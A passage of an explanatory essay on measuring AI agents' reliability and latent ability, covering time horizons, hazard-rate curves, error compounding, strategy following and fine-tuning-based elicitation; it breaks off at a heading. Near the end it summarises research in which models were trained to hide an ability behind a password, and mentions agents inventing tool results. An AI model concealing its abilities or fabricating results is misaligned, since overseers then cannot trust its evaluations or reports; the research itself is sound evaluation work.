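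The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It estimates the length of the remaining tasks. Each task has to be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals new problems.

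An agent usually attempts each task six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any success rate p:

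horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50 percent, the expression in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is h/4 and the 99 percent horizon is h/99.

Because two numbers determine the whole curve, results on very short tasks affect the horizon for long ones. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on short tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to more than two hours.

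The longest 50 percent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Of the 228 tasks in use before the November update, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either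 direction.

### Half of the tasks or half of the runs

An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent could complete the same half of all two-hour tasks every time, like Model A in the earlier comparison, or complete each of them half the time, like Model B. METR says the actual pattern is between the two. Its example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

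If the agent had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about 1.6 percent of them. So the tasks clearly differed in how hard they were for GPT-5, even though people took similar amounts of time to complete them. But each task was run only a few times, so some outcomes that looked certain may not have been, as in the aircraft tests.

Mixed results seem to have been more common on the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reports that the set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model completed four of them reliably and had an occasional capability on another ten, which it completed only some of the time. A safety evaluator would therefore count all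 14 as within the model's reach, while a buyer might count only the four it completed reliably.

METR publishes 50 and 80 percent time horizons but not a 99 percent one. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. Mistakes in the tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent will score only 99 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. A similar trend would indicate how fast the 99 percent horizon is growing but not how long it is.

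### A half-life for agents

One way to estimate the missing horizon is to assume something about how agents fail. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, borrowed a model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human time. Success then declines as a radioactive sample decays, and the 50 percent horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

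P(success) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

This is the independent-steps formula with minutes in place of steps. Only the total time matters, so six ten-minute subtasks and sixty one-minute subtasks give the same chance of success. The formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both.

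The horizon at any success rate p is a fixed fraction of the half-life:

T(p) / T₅₀ = ln p / ln 0.5

The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, as in 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by ten. If horizons at every success rate doubled every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would reach today's 50 percent horizon in about 22 months.

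Ord checked the predicted ratio of a third against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The actual ratio was about a quarter, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. Across the models METR had tested, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

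### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

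In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The estimates clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved over the years. The improvement showed up in a second parameter, which scales the hazard down by the same factor at every point in a task. If that pattern holds, horizons at all success rates will grow by the same factor, as METR expects.

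A falling hazard helps an agent on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon and hurts it on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, doubling a task's length from T₅₀ reduces the success rate from 50 to 35 percent, compared with 25 percent under a constant hazard. But for the two curves to meet at T₅₀, the falling hazard must start higher, so more of the failures come early. The horizon at success rate p becomes:

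T(p) / T₅₀ = (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

For 99 percent, the expression in brackets is 0.0145. Raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.00086, so the 99 percent horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours. The values of k and β are illustrative.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve (β = 1) |
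|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours | 243 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The buyer and the safety evaluator would therefore draw opposite conclusions if the hazard fell over the course of a task instead of staying constant. A falling hazard would greatly shorten the tasks that the buyer can trust the agent to finish, but it would more than double the length of task that the agent completes one time in ten.

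The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though the Weibull's 99 percent horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it is more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and testing how well each curve predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, but several others, including the Weibull, did about equally well. The curves nearly coincide where most of the data lie and differ at the extremes, where there are few results.

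Even the 80 percent horizon depends on the curve fitted to the data. METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of little more than an hour, whereas a constant hazard rate would predict nearly four hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the estimated 80 percent horizons of recent models by up to 100 percent.

### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard suggests that agents become less likely to fail at any given moment as they work. An agent that has understood the task and set up its tools may have passed the point where failure is most likely, or it may be finding and repairing its mistakes before they matter. The hazard falls even more steeply for people. Ord reports a k of about 0.37 for the professionals METR timed, and had suggested in 2025 that people might be better than agents at correcting failed subtasks.

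But METR's curves don't follow the hazard rate within a run. They compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task. On half of the tasks it has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and on the other half it has a 10 percent chance:

| Length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
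|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |

If the 50 percent average at one hour came from a single constant hazard, success at two hours would be 25 percent. The actual figure of 41 percent makes the second hour look much safer than the first, but this is because most of the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks, not because the agent has become more reliable. Ord described this effect in the original essay and pointed out that combining people of different ability would have the same result.

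GPT-5's results show that the hazard varies between tasks, since an agent with the same hazard on every task would rarely have succeeded or failed on every attempt at a task. This variation may not account for the whole decline, because errors in the human times probably contribute too. METR calculates that about 80 percent of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so some tasks listed as one hour might take 15 minutes or four hours. Such errors make the curve of success against task length too shallow.

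Human time may also be an uneven scale for AI difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between two and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate per human minute would look low between two and 30 minutes even if the agent were no better at recovering there.

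Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by running each task many times and recording the point at which each failed run went irretrievably wrong. If the hazard were constant within every task and fell only when the tasks were combined, the mixture of tasks would explain the decline. If the hazard also fell within individual tasks, something about the runs would have to explain that.

Apparent recovery from mistakes on long tasks might have another explanation. The early steps could be harder than the later ones, or some runs could begin with a better plan than others, so that the chance of success varies between runs of the same task. To test for recovery directly, an evaluator could save a run at its midpoint, insert a repairable mistake into one copy, and continue both copies many times. An agent that recovers well would finish nearly as often with the mistake as without it. To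 test the effect of length, an evaluator could build longer tasks from subtasks of known difficulty, arranged in random order.

### Errors that breed errors

In a controlled experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan, so any decline in accuracy came from carrying out the same simple step repeatedly.

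All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models went longer without a mistake. Every model's per-turn accuracy fell as the run went on, whereas the independent-steps formula is based on constant accuracy.

The model's accuracy might have fallen over the task because it had trouble with a longer context, or because its own earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors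 rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve this problem, while removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

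Self-conditioning matters less when a single mistake ruins the task. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 percent afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps perfectly is still 37 percent, because the higher rate starts only after the run has failed. But the average number of mistakes per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. The extra mistakes matter when an agent could have repaired one error or a customer would accept a few flaws.

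By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked out each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers.

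Reasoning also let models complete more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's steps were independent, its accuracy per step would have been about 99.99 percent.

Most leading models now reason before answering, so they may not show self-conditioning in this simple form. But an agent can't always work out each step afresh. A coding agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may already have changed several files as a result, and its later steps have to deal with those changes. Sinha and colleagues also found that self-conditioning was a significant cause of failure in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA and a simulated online shop.

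Their experiment is also relevant to the falling hazard. When every step was the same, the models became more likely to err as the run went on, the opposite of what Hamilton found across METR's tasks. The two results are compatible if much of the falling hazard in METR's data comes from the mixture of tasks. But the models that got worse answered without reasoning, while METR tests agents that can reason, use tools and correct themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

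### Longer tasks in 23,392 runs

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tests how agents' results change over a wider range of work. The researchers wrote 396 tasks, divided equally between software engineering, web research and document processing, and within each field between four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human time. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

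Few runs of the longest tasks succeed completely, so the researchers also gave partial credit. One task was to fix a slow database query. Finding the cause earned 0.25, a working fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20, and passing the tests 0.20.

| Field | Average credit on the shortest tasks | Average credit on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

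A single hazard rate per human minute can't describe both fields. Merging several long documents may take a person hours of reading but require only a few more actions from an agent than merging short ones. A long programming job, by contrast, often involves many changes that have to work together. The scores are shares of credit, not success rates, so they can't be converted into time horizons, but they suggest that a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how quickly reliability declines in other work. The ranking of the models also changed between medium and very long tasks, so a buyer with long jobs could choose the wrong model by comparing results on shorter ones.

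Khanal and colleagues measured how much success rates varied from task to task, and divided the variance on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability, not instability. Simple arithmetic may explain much of the difference between the groups. A strong model completes nearly all short tasks, so its success rates on them hardly vary, but it completes some long tasks and not others. A weaker model already has mixed results on short tasks and fails most long ones, so its variance can't rise as much. The ratio measures variation across tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task, so it doesn't show whether an agent will get the same result twice.

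The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19 percent of runs. Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a shift from coherent, though possibly mistaken, work to incoherent behaviour such as looping or inventing tool results. They attribute the high rate to the ambitious, many-step strategies that strong models pursue. Their detector flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over about five actions, so it would miss an agent that repeatedly called the same tool and might flag one that had good reason to use several tools in quick succession. Some of the apparent meltdowns may therefore be false positives caused by the ambitious strategies.

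One of the two kinds of surrounding software gave the agents a memory of earlier events. For all ten models, this software either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests this may be because a memory can preserve an agent's mistakes as well as its progress.

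## Carrying out a strategy on request

An agent can usually complete a long task in more than one way, and it may use a different one in each run. Success rates and time horizons depend only on whether runs succeed, so they can't show whether the model would follow a particular strategy if asked. Often the strategy doesn't matter; a customer who wants a refund doesn't care how the agent finds the order. But a company may need its accounts prepared by the one method its auditor accepts, and a safety evaluator who sees a dangerous strategy in a few runs needs to know whether an attacker could get the model to use it every time.

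### Usage, following and execution

Three rates describe a model's command of a strategy:

- The usage rate is how often the model uses the strategy when nobody mentions it.
- The following rate is how often it uses the strategy when told to.
- The execution rate is how often it succeeds in the runs where it follows that instruction.

The chance that the model uses a requested strategy and succeeds with it is the following rate (how often it uses the strategy when asked) multiplied by the execution rate (how often it succeeds when it uses the strategy).

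Suppose that in 5 percent of runs, a model solving geometry problems places the figure on a coordinate grid and does the rest with algebra. When told to use coordinates, it does so in 95 percent of runs and gets the right answer in 95 percent of those, so it solves the problem correctly with coordinates about 90 percent of the time. In 60 percent of runs, the model guesses an answer and works backwards from it, and no instruction changes how often it does this.

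| Strategy | Nobody mentions it | Told to use it | Told not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Working backwards | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A user who asks for coordinates in eight separate runs has a 66 percent chance of getting them in all eight, compared with less than 2 percent for working backwards. Someone who counted strategies in ordinary runs would think the model had a better command of working backwards. The last column also matters, because if working backwards tends to produce convincing but wrong solutions, telling the model not to do it gives the user no protection.

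The execution rate can also differ from the success rate in runs where the model chose the strategy without being told to, because the model may choose the strategy only on problems that suit it. A fair comparison uses the same problems with and without the instruction.

### A safe with an unknown code

Logicians who study what agents can bring about have similarly found that a way to succeed can exist without an agent being able to use it. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who doesn't know it. The safe opens if the robber types the right code, but otherwise the vault door closes and traps him.

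Early logics of strategic ability defined a strategy as any rule that assigns an action to each state of the world. For a robber who doesn't know the code to a safe, one such rule is "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on for every code. The rule always opens the safe, so these logics implied that the robber could open it. But he can't follow the rule, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is.

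The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart:

if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′)

Here q and q′ are states, ~ means the agent can't distinguish them, and s(q) is the action the strategy prescribes in q. The robber's rule breaks this condition because it prescribes different numbers in states that look identical.

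Uniformity alone isn't enough. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch, so the code won't change for a while. "Type 23087" is now a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action whatever the robber sees, and it would open the safe. The robber even knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones above it in this table:

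| Level of ability | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent may happen to succeed | The banker has yet to choose a code, and the robber may later type the right one by luck |
| A strategy that the agent could follow would succeed | The code is 23087, so typing 23087 would work |
| The agent knows that such a strategy exists | The robber knows that the code won't change |
| The agent knows which strategy it is | Somebody has told the robber the code |

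One successful run establishes only the weakest level. If an agent types a random five-digit code in each of 100,000 runs, it has about a 63 percent chance of opening the safe at least once. The record of the successful run contains a sequence of actions that opened the safe, but repeating it is no better than guessing again if the banker changes the code between runs. The agent is like Kenny's card player, who sometimes draws a red card but can't draw one on request.

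### Knowing how

Logics of knowing how put the strongest of these levels at the centre. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, proposes roughly the following condition:

an agent knows how to reach a goal ⇔ ∃σ ∀s ∀t: if plan σ leads from s to t, the goal holds in t

σ is a sequence of actions, s is any starting state that fits the stated conditions, and t is any result of carrying out σ from s. (A further clause requires that the plan never get stuck partway.) Brown's account of ability had "some action, all outcomes", and this one adds "all starting states". It excludes someone who wins the lottery by luckily buying the right ticket, because the same purchase could have lost.

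In another of Wang's examples, a patient's symptom has one of two causes. One requires treatment a followed by treatment b, and the other requires b followed by a. Each cause has a plan that cures it, but no single plan works for both. A doctor who knows only the symptom knows that some plan would work but not which one, and so doesn't know how to cure the patient. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) traces this distinction to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who separated knowing that somebody committed a murder from knowing who did.

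A plan can also depend on what the agent finds out along the way. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient in pain has an allergy. Without the allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, pills may fail but surgery will work. If the doctor can test for the allergy, "test, then choose the treatment that fits the result" is a plan that always works, so the doctor knows how to cure the pain. If no test is available, the doctor knows only that a cure exists. A coding agent that doesn't know which file contains a bug may still know how to fix it, if it can run the program to find out where the bug is.

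Someone can know how to do each of two things without knowing how to do both together. Fervari and colleagues give the example of someone who knows how to get drunk and how to drive, but not how to drive when drunk. The aircraft tests raised the same problem for the steps of an emergency procedure.

These logics require a plan that is guaranteed to work, and Wang's 2015 account leaves out probability as a first step. An evaluator could relax the condition by requiring a plan that nearly always works, as Jaster's success view does for ability. The logics also treat actions as things an agent simply selects, so nothing stops an agent from following a plan once it has identified one it can execute. A language model, however, may describe a plan correctly and have everything it needs to carry it out, yet do something else.

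### A game player and a learned policy

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always showed heads would lose to anyone who noticed, so in the standard version each player does best to show heads and tails at random, half the time each. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Because the player decides how often to show each side, anyone who sees the player show heads in some rounds can infer that the player could show heads in all of them.

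This inference fails for a learned policy. Training and the context fix the probability that a model will use a strategy, and the model has no separate step in which it sets that probability. A user can influence it only by changing the context. The highest rate at which instructions can produce a strategy S is:

A(S) = max over instructions c of P(S | c)

For the game player, A(S) is 1 for every move in the mix. A model's A(S) is at least its usage rate, because making no request counts as one of the options, but it may be no higher. The directory search in one of the Django runs therefore didn't show that the agent would search on request.

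The contrast is with an idealised player rather than with people in general, since someone who bites her nails during 60 percent of films may be unable to stop when asked. Game theory leaves out such habits, and so do evaluators who borrow its assumptions.

Several experiments show that models have poor control over their own probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked language models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and none produced the right proportions. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models playing a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes nearly always made the same move. When told what proportions to use, they usually chose whichever move was supposed to be more likely. With an external randomiser, every model came close to the stated proportions, but this didn't ensure that they chose the right proportions when playing the game. Stronger models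 do somewhat better. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that prompts could move them towards random play, especially prompts explaining that random play was the equilibrium, while weaker models stayed predictable whatever the prompt.

These results support only part of the argument. They show that a model can't necessarily set a probability to a requested value, but not that it struggles to raise one to near certainty. The models failed by being too predictable, and a model that nearly always answers "1" when asked to do so 70 percent of the time could presumably answer "1" every time. Reaching near certainty is more likely to be difficult when a strategy takes many steps, since the model has to choose the strategy at the start and then keep to it.

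An external program can sometimes supply the missing control, as the randomiser did. If a model uses a strategy in 5 percent of runs, a program that recognises the strategy could discard the runs that don't use it. The program would need 20 runs on average to find one that does, and 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The model and program together would carry out the strategy on request, although the model can't do so alone. This works for mathematics problems, where failed attempts do little harm, but not for the robber, who gets only one attempt.

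### Common strategies and successful ones

The most direct evidence that how often a model uses a strategy is a poor guide to how well it carries it out on request comes from mathematics. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,895 problems, mostly from competitions, each with one human and one model solution. They used a language model to extract the main strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted them into 30 types, such as case analysis, symmetry and prime factorisation. In geometry, people tended to add lines to the figure or look for relations within it, while models more often restated the problem in coordinates.

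The researchers then gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Strategies that were common in solutions did not necessarily help most as hints. Hints about similar triangles and prime factorisation worked better when they came from human solutions, although models used these strategies less. Hints about case analysis and coordinates often worked better when they came from models' solutions.

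To see whether stronger models had the same problem, Liang and colleagues put usage and accuracy with hints on a common scale and measured the average difference between them. It fell from 0.238 for the weakest of five models to 0.173 for GPT-5.1. The decline suggests that usage becomes a better guide as models improve, but even a model that could carry out every strategy perfectly would show a gap if it used some strategies more than others, because its accuracy would be the same for all of them.

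What Liang and colleagues call executability is also not the execution rate defined above. They count a hint as successful if the final answer is right, whether or not the model used the hinted strategy. Accuracy with a hint therefore combines two kinds of run:

accuracy = f × e + (1 − f) × b

A model's accuracy when given a hint is fe + (1 − f)b, where f is the share of runs in which it follows the hint, e is the execution rate (its success rate in those runs), and b is its success rate in the runs where it ignores the hint. Suppose one model follows the hint in 90 percent of runs and succeeds in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Another follows it in 10 percent of runs and succeeds in 20 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Both have an accuracy of 74 percent, but only the first can reliably use the strategy when told to.

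Liang and colleagues separately checked whether models used their hints. On 100 problems, GPT-5.1 judged which of up to five suggested strategies each solution had carried out correctly. Correct solutions were much more likely than wrong ones to include at least one correctly executed strategy. But a strategy counted as carried out correctly only if it contributed substantially to a valid solution, so a wrong solution could hardly include one. The judge's instructions also had the categories "attempted but incorrect", "mentioned only" and "not used". Reporting how often each category occurred, for one requested strategy at a time, would show directly how often models follow the request and how often they carry out the strategy correctly.

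For someone who only wants right answers, accuracy with hints is the more useful measure. The researchers built a system that chooses hints by predicting which ones will help a given model. On a 2025 competition, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.3 to 74.0 percent. Choosing hints by how closely their meaning matched the problem raised it only to 68.0 percent.

Training can also make a behaviour more common without making it a sign that the answer is right. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 responses from 15 small models, some of them trained to reason at length before answering. These reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25 to 85 percent of responses, compared with 4 to 28 percent for the others. But answers to text questions were about 14 percentage points less likely to be right when the response expressed uncertainty.

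Much of that difference probably reflects harder questions. Among eight responses to the same question from one reasoning model, those that expressed uncertainty were about as accurate as those that didn't. Responses that corrected an earlier step, another behaviour more common in reasoning models, were 27 points more accurate than those that didn't. So a common behaviour can be a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and comparing responses to different questions can be misleading. Nobody asked these models to express uncertainty or correct themselves, so the study measures how they use these behaviours unprompted, not how well they follow a request to use them.

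### Why computer-use agents vary

Agents that operate a computer can approach the same task in many ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports results from ten runs of an agent using GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The agent completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent in all ten runs. The researchers tried to find out how much of this inconsistency came from random variation, ambiguous instructions and changing plans.

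To reduce random variation, researchers set the temperature to zero and used software that kept the order of calculations fixed. Pass^3, the chance of succeeding in three runs out of three, rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for the agent OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. When each agent also wrote a plan once and reused it in every run, pass^3 was 18.8 percent for OpenCUA, 16.9 percent for UI-TARS and 21.9 percent for the Qwen model, so fixing the plan did not make any of them reliable. A fixed plan may be a bad one, and small changes on the screen can still disrupt it. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

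Ambiguous instructions had a clearer effect. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the scoring program would check. Starting from these clarified tasks, they then had a model study earlier runs, including which ones had succeeded, and write a plan for the next runs. They revised the plan once more after another round. The table gives pass^3 at each stage:

| Model | Original task | Clarified task | With a plan from earlier runs | With a revised plan |
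|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the task helped all three models, so some of the original failures came from wrong guesses about what the task required. An agent that guesses right only some of the time lacks information rather than skill. Feedback during the task helped further. When a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries, Kimi K2.5's pass^3 rose to 63.4 percent, compared with 49.6 percent when it learned only that it had failed. A real user could give such explanations only after noticing the mistake.

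Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude tends to work through code, which made it harder for the model reviewing its runs to identify what had changed. The study concludes that variation in strategy is a key cause of unreliability. Its results are consistent with that, but it did not report how often agents followed their plans. An agent that fails may have abandoned a good plan or followed a bad one, and these problems need different fixes. The researchers also tested the plans on the same tasks they were written for, so the plans could have given agents facts about a task as well as a method.

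### Whether a better prompt would work

As with other capabilities, an evaluator who can't get a strategy on request may not have found the right prompt. A small amount of further training might also make a rare strategy common, but the training could be adding an ability rather than revealing one. Similarly, telling the robber the code gives him the ability to open the safe, but doesn't show that he had that ability before.

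To show that a prompt makes a strategy available, an evaluator could measure how often the model uses the strategy when asked, as well as its accuracy on new tasks. If the model also almost never uses the strategy when told to avoid it, the user can control its use in both directions. The prompt should name the strategy without supplying the solution. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes a procedure that could help, in which a model summarises a response's method in one sentence of at most 25 words, leaving out facts specific to the problem. An evaluator could prompt a model with such a summary of one of its own rare successes and test whether it can use the method again on similar problems.

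Even a general description of a strategy may teach the model the method, as the prompt explaining column addition might. To check for this, evaluators can give the same prompt to a comparable model that never uses the strategy unasked. If that model then does equally well, the prompt may be supplying most of the method. If only the original model improves, the prompt is more likely drawing on something the model had already learned in training.

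Some evidence from inside models supports the view that a model can have the ability to carry out a strategy it rarely uses. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares reasoning models with their base models. The researchers steered the base models, altering their internal activity during text generation to bring out reasoning behaviours at suitable moments. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours that the base model already has. But for QwQ-32B, which had also learned from worked examples of reasoning, steering closed only about 20 percent of the performance gap with its base model. The researchers think that such models acquire or substantially refine some of their reasoning methods during training. Reinforcement learning on a model's rare successes could likewise make a strategy reliable by making an existing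 ability easier to use or by building a new one.

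## Training a model to test for hidden ability

If an evaluator can't get a model to do a task by prompting, they can train it on the task and see whether it improves. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, so unlike prompting, it changes the model itself. If the model performs well after only a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) justify such tests by noting that people have repeatedly brought out abilities that a model had not shown before, sometimes long after its release.

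*The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then compared methods for recovering the ability without it. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the opening words of the model's answer each worked moderately well. Steering the model's internal activity was not effective.

### The Codex definition of "capable"

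The researchers who introduced Codex had already built fine-tuning into a definition of "capable" in 2021. For Chen and colleagues, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent, meaning that it doesn't show in the model's ordinary behaviour. Either of two conditions is enough:

- Somebody can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, by altering its internals, or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities and doesn't add new ones.
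- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model that can't write good code from one that can but doesn't. Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Its performance after good code showed that it could write better code. Chen and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that a little fine-tuning would enable Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could write the better code users wanted and, on that assumption, could recognise when they wanted it.

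The definition is partly circular. Fine-tuning counts only if it draws on latent capabilities, but an evaluator runs the test to find out whether the model has them. Fine-tuning within the data limit could also teach a model a great deal. If the model's original training used 10 trillion tokens, a thousandth of that is 10 billion, or roughly 100,000 books. To apply the condition about other tasks, an evaluator has to know how the model does them. LOOK-UP, the imaginary system with a table of falling times, predicts distances without doing any multiplication, so its predictions don't show that it can multiply.

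### Measuring how much the training supplied

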